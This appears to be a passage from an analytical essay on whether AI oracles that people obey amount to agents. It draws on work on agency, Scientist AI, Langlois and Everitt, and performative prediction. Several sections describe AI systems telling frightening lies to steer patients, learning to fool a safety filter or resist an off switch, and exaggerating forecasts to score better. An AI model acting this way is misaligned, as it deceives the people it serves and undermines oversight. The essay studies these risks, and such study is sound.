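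A person with no oracle would pass nearly every test in the last column, so the column is less informative than it looks. It would be more informative if the user and the oracle together pursued something that the user wouldn't have pursued alone.

### The person as the stick

Several of these verdicts changed when the system's boundary moved. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable, and that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame. They use four conditions adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to pursue it. The last two were a single condition, normativity, in the earlier account. A bigger change is that Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to draw its own boundary, whereas Abel and colleagues think observers can draw it in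 many reasonable ways.

Each condition requires a choice, and each choice affects the obeyed oracle:

- **Boundary:** it could enclose the program, the program and its user, or those two and the developers.
- **Source of action:** this depends on which variables a causal model includes. If the model contains the instruction and the turn but not the driver's decision to obey, the turn seems to originate in the phone.
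- **Goal:** any behavior fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, so one needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptation:** a planner that changes its route in heavy traffic is adaptive if any response to input counts, but not if following the same fixed rule counts as no change.

An example from the physicist Niels Bohr illustrates how the boundary between an agent and its surroundings can depend on the activity. When someone feels their way down a dark staircase with a stick, they use it like a longer arm, so it may count as part of what acts and senses. When someone is deciding whether to buy the same stick, it is an object in their surroundings.

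When a user obeys an oracle, the user can be seen as the stick in the staircase example. The oracle acts on the world through the user, who carries out its answers and may report what happened. If the user is reliable enough, drawing the boundary around both seems as natural as including the stick in the earlier example. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) draw a similarly wide boundary in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. Their "agentic system" includes the human who sets the task and approves actions, and they argue that such a system can have abilities that its components lack.

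But the reversal isn't perfect. A stick never picks up a person, whereas the user decides to open the program, types the question and can close it again. Also, adding a stick to a person extends an agent that was already there, but a stick leaning against a wall doesn't become part of an agent. So the person can be the oracle's stick only if the oracle is already an agent. Moving the boundary to include the person doesn't establish that. It can show that if the oracle is an agent, its having only a person to act through is no reason to leave that person outside the boundary.

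The same point applies to a suggestion by Fred Cummins, reported by Tomczyk, to treat a kitten and the mother that moves it as a single system. That system contains the source of the movement and meets all three of Barandiaran's conditions, but the kitten is no more an agent than before.

### The Chinese room

One commenter on the Scientist AI announcement by Bengio and colleagues asked whether this might be a "Chinese room", where the model and the way people use it together form an agent even though neither is one separately. The commenter distinguished this from the obvious possibility that an agent could use the model.

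The Chinese room is a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person copies out the symbols that the rules prescribe and passes them back, and the people outside think they are corresponding with a fluent speaker. Searle argued that the person doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either, since it would have nothing that the person lacks. The systems reply is that the person is only one component, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle responded that the person could memorize the rulebook and leave the room, and would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

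The person in the Chinese room is like an obedient user, reading instructions and carrying them out without asking what they are for. The systems reply seems easier to defend for agency than for understanding, because an optimizing system only has to keep reaching its target, while one can doubt that any amount of correct behavior adds up to understanding. Raymond D's chess classifier fits the commenter's idea, since neither the classifier nor the rule "play the highest-rated move" is an agent, but together they play to win. The example also suggests an answer to a question raised later in the same discussion: an oracle trained only for truth could still push the world in some direction when people use it in a very straightforward way, if the rule they follow for using it favors that direction.

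Searle's response is also weaker here. Suppose a driver memorizes every direction the restaurant owner's route planner would give, for every junction and all traffic conditions, and throws away the phone. The whole system is now in the driver's head. The driver will still go past the restaurant after the bypass opens, without ever having wanted to see it. So a person's behavior can serve a goal that the person neither has nor knows about. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the norm still belongs to the restaurant owner and not to the system. They would be right on their definition, but the thought experiment doesn't settle which definition to use.

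### Whether a frame-relative question has an answer

If the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary, asking whether an obeyed oracle is an agent might seem pointless. Anyone can get a "yes" by treating the oracle and its user as one system, or a "no" by considering only the program.

Relativity alone doesn't have this consequence. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both speeds are definite. But Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which makes the objection harder to dismiss. They suggest a possible solution, based on Dennett, in which one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain. They leave developing such a principle and comparing it with others to future research.

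Suppose a driver takes the planner's suggested turn at 20 junctions in a row. One forecaster assumes that the planner is steering and gives each of these turns a probability of 95 percent. Another ignores the planner, relies on the driver's past habits and gives each turn 70 percent. The first forecaster therefore gave the whole trip a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, which is about 450 times the second forecaster's 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. Treating the driver as an actuator clearly works better for predicting turns, and it does so because of how the driver behaves, whatever words we use to describe the case.

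The same frame doesn't help predict where the car will go tomorrow, because the driver chooses the destination. It also predicts wrongly at a closed bridge if the driver can see the barrier and the planner has no data on it. So the best frame for prediction depends on the question. Prediction still helps settle the disagreement, because people who differ over whether the obeyed oracle is an agent can compare what they expect to happen.

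This method has two limits. The best frame depends partly on who is predicting, which Orseau and colleagues accept by calling their probability subjective. Someone who could run the planner's code, for example, wouldn't need to refer to its goals to predict its answers. The more serious limit is that a frame can be tested only under conditions that have already occurred, so a perfect record from before the bypass opened wouldn't expose the restaurant owner's planner. To expose it, someone would have to change the conditions deliberately or find out how the program selects its answers.

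## Whether answers are actions and how they are chosen

Defenders of oracles can also reply that the argument misdescribes what an oracle does, and this reply doesn't depend on where anyone draws the system's boundary. A steering command makes a car turn, whereas "the left road is faster" is a statement that is true or false whether or not anyone takes that road. On this view, an answer doesn't become an action when a person acts on it, just as a dictionary doesn't become the author of a letter when a person uses it to write one.

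### Ratings and moves

Raymond D's chess classifier is a problem for the simplest form of this reply. Relabeling the program's ratings as moves turns it into a player, though nothing inside the program has changed. In the same comment on Bengio and colleagues' work, Raymond D pointed out that a language model can also be viewed as "merely" predicting the next piece of text. Almost any system can be described as a non-agent, so the fact that such a description exists is very weak evidence that the system isn't an agent.

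The label supports neither side, because renaming a system's outputs doesn't change how dangerous the system is. This is as true of a classifier whose ratings are called "moves" as it is of a chess player whose moves are called "ratings".

How the program was trained could matter, though. Suppose one developer trains a classifier on an archive of positions and scores each rating by how close it comes to the chance of winning with good play on both sides. Another developer has a club player always play the top-rated move, and adjusts the classifier after every loss. If the player handles complicated positions badly, the second classifier will learn to rate quiet moves highest, even where a sharp sacrifice is stronger. Its ratings are less accurate, but this player wins more games by following them. Both programs print a number beside each move, but only the second program's numbers depend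 on who will follow them.

### What an answer says and what it brings about

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts in a single utterance. The locutionary act is saying something with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as asserting, promising or warning. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as persuading or frightening the listener. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), these distinctions are now close to canonical.

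*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies them to a language model that tells a user "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. The model produces the sentence, presents it as something it is in a position to know, and leads the user to rely on it.

Every answer both asserts something, which we can check for truth, and has effects, which can be large if the listener always acts on it. Defenders of oracles are thinking of the assertion, while critics are thinking of the effects. But a statement can have an effect that played no part in the choice of words. Suppose a station's departure board shows that a train leaves in two minutes, and forty people start running. The board would show the same thing if the platform were empty. If the station manager later has it show every train as leaving a minute early, because passengers then board faster, the manager is choosing the words to make people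 run. Passengers who always run when the board shows that a train is about to leave may never notice the change.

Austin's three acts don't separate these cases or explain what is wrong with the model's answer about the meeting, because a model that had looked at the calendar would perform the same three acts with the same sentence. *The Polite Liar* traces the fault to how developers select the words, through training that rewards models for pleasing people whether or not what they assert is true.

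### Answers that ignore the response

A commenter in the 2025 discussion of the Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues put the reply more strongly. People worry about powerful agents, the commenter wrote, because their outputs are "selected to cause certain outcomes", even when somebody is trying to prevent those outcomes. If people respond to an agent differently, it has to produce different outputs to get the same result. An oracle is supposed to choose its answers by a criterion, something like truth, that doesn't depend on what people will do next. Its answers would therefore stay the same if people responded differently, and the results would change.

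The distinction between truth-selected and outcome-selected answers is better than the one between statements and actions. A system gives a truth-selected answer because the answer scores best for accuracy, whatever people do with it. A system gives an outcome-selected answer because giving it is expected to lead to a certain result. The same sentence can be selected in either way, and an obedient user can carry it out in both cases.

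The commenter assumed that the builders had made an oracle to this specification, which is the hard part. The commenter also explicitly set aside predictions that come true because people act on them.

### The mouse, the ice and the thermostat

The definition of an agent that Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2022, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently, expresses the same idea more exactly. Their main illustration is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

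0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. So it goes right. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that has learned of this goes left.

The ice matters more for oracles. Suppose it makes the mouse slip the wrong way three times out of four. The mouse's best way to reach the right side is now to set off to the left, and by doing so it finds the cheese with probability 0.70. The cheese hasn't moved, but the mouse's choices now have the opposite effect, so an agent would reverse them.

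The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before a system settles on its policy from changes made afterwards. If somebody moves the cheese once, after the mouse has learned where it usually is, the mouse still goes to the right and finds nothing, but that doesn't count against its being an agent.

A thermostat is a borderline case. If somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. Because it doesn't adapt, the thermostat isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with its design process does adapt. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. After training, the policy is frozen and wouldn't respond to a change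 in what its actions do. But training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as part of the agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

The adaptation test for an oracle is whether its answers would change if people responded to them differently and the system, or the process that made it, could take account of this. The web page *What is an agent?* gives an example in which people consistently start doing the opposite of what a system advises. A system that isn't an agent keeps giving the same advice, while an agent with the goal of making people successful starts giving the opposite advice.

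A test for agency is easy to pass if it includes the process that created the system. If cooks everywhere started doing the opposite of what they read in recipes, recipe authors would eventually rewrite them, so a recipe book together with its author passes. There, we know the author has the goal and could ask about it. With a trained oracle, an algorithm made millions of small adjustments and nobody chose the individual answers, so they may serve a result that no person had in mind.

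### When the truth itself changes

The test can also give a false alarm, because the true answer to some questions depends on what people do. Another example from Kenton and colleagues shows how, and it closely resembles an obeyed oracle. Many reinforcement-learning systems have a critic, which estimates how much reward each possible action would bring, and an actor, which takes the action with the highest estimate. In the example, the critic's only goal is for its estimates to match the reward that follows, and the actor's only goal is to follow the critic.

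If actions began to have different effects, the critic's estimates would have to change to stay accurate, but the actor would keep following the estimates regardless of the effects. Kenton and colleagues' procedure classifies both parts as agents, but neither has reward as its goal. Someone who treated only the critic as an agent could conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward at all, a conclusion Kenton and colleagues call incorrect. The incentive to control the reward is clear when they model the two parts as one system.

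This is a problem for the strong version of the reply. Selecting the critic's estimates for accuracy doesn't stop the critic and an obedient actor from pursuing reward together. But it does remove any reason for the critic to misreport an estimate to get more reward, since a wrong estimate lowers the critic's score.

To avoid the false alarm, the test should use a question whose correct answer stays the same however people respond to it, such as "Which treatment cures more of the people who take it?" If the test instead asked "What will happen to this patient after you answer?", even a perfectly accurate program would change its answer if the patient's habits changed.

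### Two things a program could maximize

Arbital was a website that explained ideas in AI alignment and other subjects. Its article *Advanced nonagent* describes a loop in which a standard agent observes the world, models it, forecasts the effects of its possible actions, chooses the action with the best expected consequences and carries it out. An oracle seems to interrupt this loop at the last step, because a person decides whether to carry out the answer.

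Arbital objects that limiting a program to a text channel changes nothing inside the program. If it still outputs whatever text it expects to have the best consequences, then printing the text is its action, and the text's readers are part of the environment it is optimizing. Such a program is still an agent, even though its designers may think of the text as a suggestion.

A planning oracle could differ from this by changing how the program chooses. Let m be the message, let U measure how good the outcome is, and let do(m) mean that the program outputs m. The agent with a text channel chooses m to maximize

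E[U | do(m)]

which is the expected value of the outcome once the message is out. The planning oracle that Arbital describes chooses m to maximize

E[U | do(m), person obeys]

which is the expected value if the person also does what the message says. Splitting up the agent's expectation shows why this matters:

E[U | do(m)] = P(obeys | m) × E[U | do(m), obeys] + P(disobeys | m) × E[U | do(m), disobeys]

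The chance that the person obeys depends on the message. If following the advice leads to better results than ignoring it, the agent can raise its score by making the message more persuasive, even if that makes the message less true. The planning oracle assumes that the person will obey, so a more persuasive message doesn't raise its score.

### Two treatments

Suppose treatment A cures 70 percent of the patients who take it and treatment B cures 40 percent. A patient asks a program which one works better. A patient who doesn't follow the advice takes the other treatment. One program chooses its answer for being true, and another chooses whichever answer it expects to lead to the most cures.

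If the patient obeys, both programs answer A, and the patient has a 70 percent chance of a cure. If the patient always does the opposite, the truth-selecting program still answers A, so the patient takes B and the chance falls to 40 percent. The outcome-selecting program answers B, so the patient takes A and the chance stays at 70 percent.

A more ordinary patient follows plain advice about half the time. "A works better" then leads to a cure in

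0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 percent

of cases. But suppose the same patient would follow a frightening falsehood, such as "without A you will be dead within a month", 95 percent of the time. The chance of a cure after hearing it is

0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 40 = 68.5 percent

and the outcome-selecting program tells the lie.

| How the patient responds | Truth-selected answer | Outcome-selected answer |
|---|---|---|
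| Always follows the advice | A works better (70 percent cured) | A works better (70 percent cured) |
| Always does the opposite | A works better (40 percent cured) | B works better (70 percent cured) |
| Follows plain advice half the time and the frightening falsehood 95 percent of the time | A works better (55 percent cured) | Without A you will be dead within a month (68.5 percent cured) |

The lie cures 13.5 more patients in every hundred, so one could defend it. But a patient who hears it can no longer use the program to find out how ill they are, and would have to wonder whether anything else it says is true.

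If a patient follows a message with probability f, the chance of a cure is 40 + 30f percent, provided the message names A. The lie therefore raises the chance of a cure by 30 × (f after the lie − f after the plain answer) percentage points. For a perfectly obedient patient, both values of f are 1 and the gain is zero, so the program has no reason to manipulate them.

It also means that the obedient patient learns nothing about which program they have. A thousand consultations in which the program said A and the patient took A are what we would expect from either one. To tell them apart, somebody has to vary the patient's response or look at how the developers trained the program. Varying the response helps only if the program can take account of it. An outcome-trained program that was trained on obedient patients and then frozen might go on saying A to a contrary patient, just as the thermostat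 goes on switching on the altered heater. The informative experiment would be to train two copies from scratch, one with obedient patients and one with contrary patients, and compare their answers to the same question.

### Taking obedience for granted

A planning oracle that assumes obedience would recommend A to all three patients, so in this example it gives the same answers as the truth-selecting program. This is because it answers a factual question about which plan would work best if somebody carried it out.

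The commenter who gave the stronger form of the reply thought that having an oracle print plans was much less worrying than connecting it to the world in a loop. Another participant found this plausible but not certain, and asked for a clear reason. One possible reason is that the oracle has no incentive to persuade anyone. But its plans could still be bad, because it searches for whatever scores highest, and an obedient person would carry out a terrible plan as faithfully as a good one.

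Assuming that the person obeys can also lead to bad advice. If the program estimates results among people who actually follow a plan, it will favor plans that only healthy people can follow. "Run ten kilometers every morning" would look like an excellent treatment for heart disease, because the patients who manage it are mostly well already. The program should instead estimate what would happen if a given patient carried out the plan, whether or not that patient is likely to.

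Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved that some ordinary learning algorithms behave as if their choices always took effect. They studied agents whose supervisor sometimes overrides them, so that the action that happens isn't always the one the agent chose. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of each action from this equation:

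Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the last term is the value of the best action in the situation that follows. The equation has no term for the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt showed that a policy that satisfies the equation is optimal for a world without overrides, even if the agent was often overridden while learning. Such an agent has no incentive to hide from the supervisor or disable an off switch.

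Algorithms that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward do have this incentive. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which a learned filter blocked an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter. But an agent that ignores overrides also fails to notice and avoid damage to its own body.

The same idea could work for a program that recommends treatments in a clinic. If the developers credit each cure to the treatment the patient took, the program learns which treatment works, even from patients who don't follow its advice. Crediting the cure to the program's recommendation would instead teach it which recommendations lead to cures, whether or not patients follow them.

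### Why designers may want the other kind

People often ignore advice, and a program designed as if they always follow it can give them bad advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71 percent of the time, which cut profitability by almost 6 percent. They also cite the World Health Organization's observation that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50 percent.

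Suppose a ten-day course of tablets cures 90 percent of the patients who finish it and nobody else, while a single injection cures 60 percent. If only half the patients finish the course, the tablets cure 45 percent, so a doctor should recommend the injection, but a planning oracle that assumes every patient will finish the course recommends the tablets.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model this by giving each user an adherence level θ between 0 and 1. What the user actually does is then a mixture:

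actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

"The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice" looks for the recommendations that lead to the best decisions when people don't always follow them. It shows that even if people rarely deviate, a system that ignores this can perform arbitrarily badly, worse than if nobody had given any advice. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba has applied a cruder version of the idea in its warehouses. It changed the recommended box size for orders where workers seemed likely to overrule the recommendation, which reduced overruling by 19 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent.

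These systems choose advice for its results and pass the adaptation test, but they don't have to be manipulative. As long as θ is a fixed number, the program can adjust to disobedience but gains nothing by trying to reduce it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also consider versions in which adherence depends on the recommended action, so the program benefits from recommending things that people will accept. If adherence also depended on how the program worded its advice, the frightening falsehood could score highest. A designer could arrive at such a program through a series of reasonable improvements, without ever deciding to build one that lies.

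### From trial records to hospital profits

The participant who thought that training decides whether a model is an agent later widened "train" to "create", to include any software that people build around the model. On this view, whether the system is an agent depends on what it is trying to do, not on how people respond to its outputs. This fits well with Kenton and colleagues' practice of including the creation process. The disagreement with people who think use also matters is then mostly about when creation ends. Someone who writes an elaborate prompt is arguably still creating the system, but a patient who takes the recommended tablets is not.

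The spectrum of training methods that came up in the same discussion, from scoring outputs directly to rewarding a rising stock price, combines four features. The commenter thought that a dangerous agent was more likely when

- the training score depends heavily on outcomes,
- developers measure those outcomes over a long period,
- the system often acts on the world and quickly gets the results back, and
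- the outcomes depend on a long chain of events outside the system.

The medical program could sit almost anywhere on this spectrum. Its developers could score it against a fixed set of trial records, by whether each patient recovers within a month, or by the hospital's profits over ten years. In the last case, it could score well by recommending effective treatments, but also by steering the sickest patients elsewhere or flattering the doctors who send the most referrals. Training could find these strategies even if nobody had thought of them beforehand.

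Training for accuracy on fixed data can still produce an agent. The commenter's example was a model trained to reproduce the outputs of a system from the other end of the spectrum, but the commenter considered it unrepresentative. Raymond D worried about a more common case, in which a system learns to predict agents over long periods. Any such system will come to understand how agents achieve their goals, and one that learns to predict deceptive agents might apply the pattern to itself.

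Decision transformers, which Raymond D mentioned, are a good illustration. Developers train such a network on records of games, each with its final score, to predict the next move. During training the network plays no games, and nobody rewards it for winning. But if a user gives it the start of a record labeled with a high score, it predicts the sort of move a high-scoring player would make, so someone who plays the predicted moves will often play well. If the rules had been different, the successful players would have made different moves, and the network would have learned those from the records instead.

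Arbital similarly argued that a program built only to match human outputs may have to reproduce the human habit of imagining consequences and choosing between them, which would bring back the dangers of planning. The danger therefore depends on what the program is predicting, as well as on whether its training score measures accuracy. For example, a program can answer "What would a winning player do here?" with perfect accuracy, and a user who carries out that answer is playing to win.

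### Cutting training off from results

The designers of Scientist AI want it to predict agents without being one. *AI Safety* (2026) summarizes their main rule, consequence-invariance, as training that does not reward the Predictor for causing the changes it forecasts. In the treatment example, the Predictor could estimate that the frightening falsehood would lead to more cures, but training would not reward it for producing those cures.

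Bengio and colleagues write that, in practice, the rule bars developers from feeding the results of the Predictor's answers back into the current training run and from choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by how well each did after release. Following the second prohibition would take some discipline, because a company would normally keep the version that gave its customers better results. The rule allows developers to record what happened and include it as ordinary data in a later run.

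They also give the rule a mathematical form, based on swapping futures. Take two future events that are equally likely before anyone sees the data, such as a fair coin landing heads or tails next year. Now exchange heads and tails throughout, both in the world and in the Predictor's answers. If Q is the original Predictor, σQ is the Predictor after the swap and J is the training score, the rule requires that

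J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every swap that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. The steps of training must be equally indifferent to the swap. Suppose training favored a Predictor because its answers somehow made heads more likely. The swap would turn it into a Predictor that made tails more likely, and its score would fall. Training would then violate the rule. A Predictor that gives exactly the right probabilities satisfies a matching condition of its own, but one with uneven errors may not, which is why Bengio and colleagues impose the rule on training and don't expect every half-trained Predictor to satisfy it. They admit that it is hard to check by observing a system's behavior, and that the link between this condition and the plain-language rule needs more work.

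Fixed data would not be enough without this rule. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommender systems from pushing people toward extreme views, which can make their clicks easier to predict. The system would maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. But developers would probably build that model from past clicks. If recommendations affected people's opinions differently, the data, the model and eventually the recommendations would all be different too, so the system would still be influencing people in a goal-directed way. Similarly, a medical program could learn to tell the frightening falsehood by practicing on a simulated patient. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this because it is scored on whether its predictions about people are correct, never on whether real or simulated people respond in a preferred way.

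The 2025 version of this argument contrasted Scientist AI with a reward-maximizing agent that "alters the real world to increase its reward". Raymond D was not convinced and called this description importantly wrong. One reason to agree is that reinforcement learning, like Scientist AI's training, only adjusts a program's parameters. The two kinds of training differ in what the score measures, but a score doesn't fully determine what a program will do in new situations.

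Raymond D also argued that several models of the world might fit the data equally well and give different, entirely consistent answers to all our questions. A superintelligent system could choose among them, and we wouldn't be able to tell. In principle, Scientist AI has no such choice, because its target is an average over all the theories that fit, weighted by their probability. Real training only approximates that average, and the errors leave some room for such a choice.

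How much this matters depends on how rare dangerous programs are among accurate ones. Another participant in the discussion imagined developers drawing a network's parameters at random until the network scored well, instead of using the usual training method, and doubted that anyone would consider this safer. The share R in LawZero's safety theorem measures almost exactly the risk of drawing a dangerous network this way, and LawZero expects R to be tiny. Anyone who would be nervous about using the randomly drawn network has a reason to doubt that expectation.

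Arbital raised the opposite concern, that a program which only computes probabilities might be safe but useless. To solve hard problems, a program must choose what to work on next, and the natural way is to choose whatever will help most. Scientist AI has a component for this, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, for the Predictor to assess. The system therefore makes some internal choices based on their results, although the result in question is a better prediction. Bengio and colleagues concede that a hidden optimizer could in principle survive in the network in a form that is never put into words. They argue that it could do serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of errors, and that nothing in training favors such a pattern.

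### Where chat models fall

Today's chat models are not truth-selecting oracles, even when people use them only to answer questions. Developers first train them to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. That stage is near the accuracy end of the spectrum, but people with goals wrote most of the text. Bengio and colleagues think a model that learns to imitate this text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

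Developers then train the models to give answers that people rate highly. This moves them up the spectrum because the score now depends on an answer's effect on a reader, though that effect is immediate and usually limited to the reader. LawZero describes this as training models to "care", in its minimal sense of the word, about the consequences of their outputs. Rewarding models for completing tasks with software tools, a newer practice, moves them further up, and longer tasks move them further still. These models are still far from a system that learns from a stock price over several years.

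A chat model might well say that treatment A works better and would probably be right. But its developers never rewarded it for curing the patient, and they rewarded accuracy only as far as raters could recognize and preferred it. If raters started to prefer blunt answers, the next round of training would produce a blunter model. A chat model together with its training process therefore passes the adaptation test, but it adapts to the reactions of raters, who are usually not the people who will act on its answers.

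## Predictions that come true because people act on them

The commenter who defended truth-selected answers set aside predictions that come true because people act on them. Such predictions are hard to set aside for an obeyed oracle, because its user acts on every answer. A forecast that a bank will fail can make the bank fail. Such questions may have more than one accurate answer, and the adaptation test gives false alarms on them.

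*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. According to the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), this happens whenever a model's prediction concerns people. That seems too broad when nobody acts on the prediction, but an obedient user always acts on it. Acting on a prediction can also make it false. A doctor predicts heart disease so that the patient can avoid it, and if a route planner predicts that a bridge will be clear and sends thousands of obedient drivers there, the bridge will soon be congested.

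### Forecasts that stay accurate after publication

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, invented companies whose profits depend partly on what an oracle predicts, because investors and customers read the prediction:

actual profit = 0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × predicted profit

The undisturbed profit is what the company would earn if nobody read a prediction. Suppose it is 6. If the oracle predicts 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the prediction is too low. A prediction of 7.8 is also too low, because the company then earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88.

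A fixed point is a forecast that is accurate once people have read it. Here it is the number p for which

p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × p

so p = 4.2 / 0.4 = 10.5. The oracle predicts 10.5 and the company earns 10.5, which is 75 percent more than it would have earned without a prediction. The forecast is perfectly accurate and also responsible for much of the profit.

The distance between the fixed point and the undisturbed profit depends on how strongly people react. If the 0.6 in the rule were 0.9, the fixed point would be 42. Obedience matters because an audience that does whatever a forecast suggests will tend to react strongly. A strong reaction can also create several fixed points, but there is exactly one if any change in the forecast moves the outcome by at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of that change.

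Long before anyone proposed an AI oracle, economists worried that forecasts could affect the outcomes they predict. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast could make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that an accurate public forecast can exist. Their proofs assume that a small change in the forecast doesn't cause a sudden jump in how people react.

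In an example from Perdomo, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. Because of this jump, no single forecast is accurate, but a forecaster that picks at random between 50 percent and very slightly more is right on average, or calibrated. Perdomo proved that forecasters can always find such calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react.

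In this example, though, the calibrated forecast is about as uninformative as a coin toss, with an expected squared error of about 0.25. A forecast of zero would make the event almost impossible and have an error of only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer events as well as match them. Someone who wants an oracle because it doesn't steer events would draw nearly the opposite conclusion.

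### A bank with two accurate forecasts

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast of whether a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is at least 50 percent, depositors rush to withdraw their money and failure becomes 99 percent likely. If it is lower, they stay calm and failure is 10 percent likely. Both 10 percent and 99 percent are fixed points, meaning that either forecast would be accurate if published, so an instruction to tell the truth doesn't settle which one to publish.

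A reward for accuracy does settle it. Count the outcome as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and measure accuracy by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The expected errors are

at 99 percent: 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

at 10 percent: 0.10 × 0.90² + 0.90 × 0.10² = 0.09

A forecaster that takes its own influence into account therefore has about one-ninth the error if it announces that the bank will fail, because a bank in the middle of a run is easier to predict. It has this reason to announce the failure even if it has no aim of harming the bank.

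The expected squared error at a fixed point q is q(1 − q), which is largest at 50 percent and shrinks toward 0 and 100. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every rule that rewards honesty most when forecasts have no influence. A fixed point that lies between others never gets the best score. The paper's bank-run example has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. By squared error, the 60 percent forecast does worst and the other two tie, so the pressure is toward predictability and not necessarily toward disaster. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one", so this isn't very reassuring.

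The best-scoring forecast may not even be accurate. Suppose the chance of failure is always 30 percent plus half the forecast. The only fixed point is 60 percent, where the expected squared error is 0.24. If the forecaster announces certain failure instead, the bank fails with probability 80 percent and the expected error is

0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20

so exaggerating pays. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that this is the normal case. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

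These calculations assume a forecaster that exploits its influence. Developers may never have intended to build one, but Hudson lists several ways they could do so by accident. A model might learn to search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Companies might keep whichever models score best after release, which is one reason LawZero has a rule against choosing versions that way. A model trained only on old data, which its answers could not change, might still start to use its influence once it had some.

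Oesterheld and colleagues also describe training methods that treat the outcome as given while adjusting the forecast. These methods can settle on a fixed point without favoring the more predictable one, but the starting forecast then determines which fixed point they reach. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, a first guess of 60 percent leads to 99 percent, and a first guess of 30 percent leads to 10 percent. An oracle trained this way would have no preference for the bank failing, but its forecast could still cause the failure.

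### Changing how forecasts earn their score

One possible solution is a better scoring rule. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model of yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some rule brings the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. But the stakes then become very uneven. A human expert could have to be paid millions of dollars for accurate forecasts near two-thirds and a few cents for accurate forecasts near one-half. For three or more outcomes, no rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point.

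Even for two outcomes, these rules favor either the highest or the lowest fixed point. The designers could pick a rule that favors the lowest chance of failure, but that would give the oracle a stake in whether the bank survives.

Hudson proposes asking for a separate forecast for each action the user might take. The answer to "What happens if I take this action?" no longer depends on how the user reacts to the forecast. However, the forecasts now influence which action the user takes. In an example Hudson borrows from earlier work, one action has a 50 percent chance of a good result and another has a 25 percent chance, and the user always takes the action with the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the user takes the better action, and the expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better action has only a 20 percent chance, the user takes the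 other one and never discovers the lie. The expected squared error then falls to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

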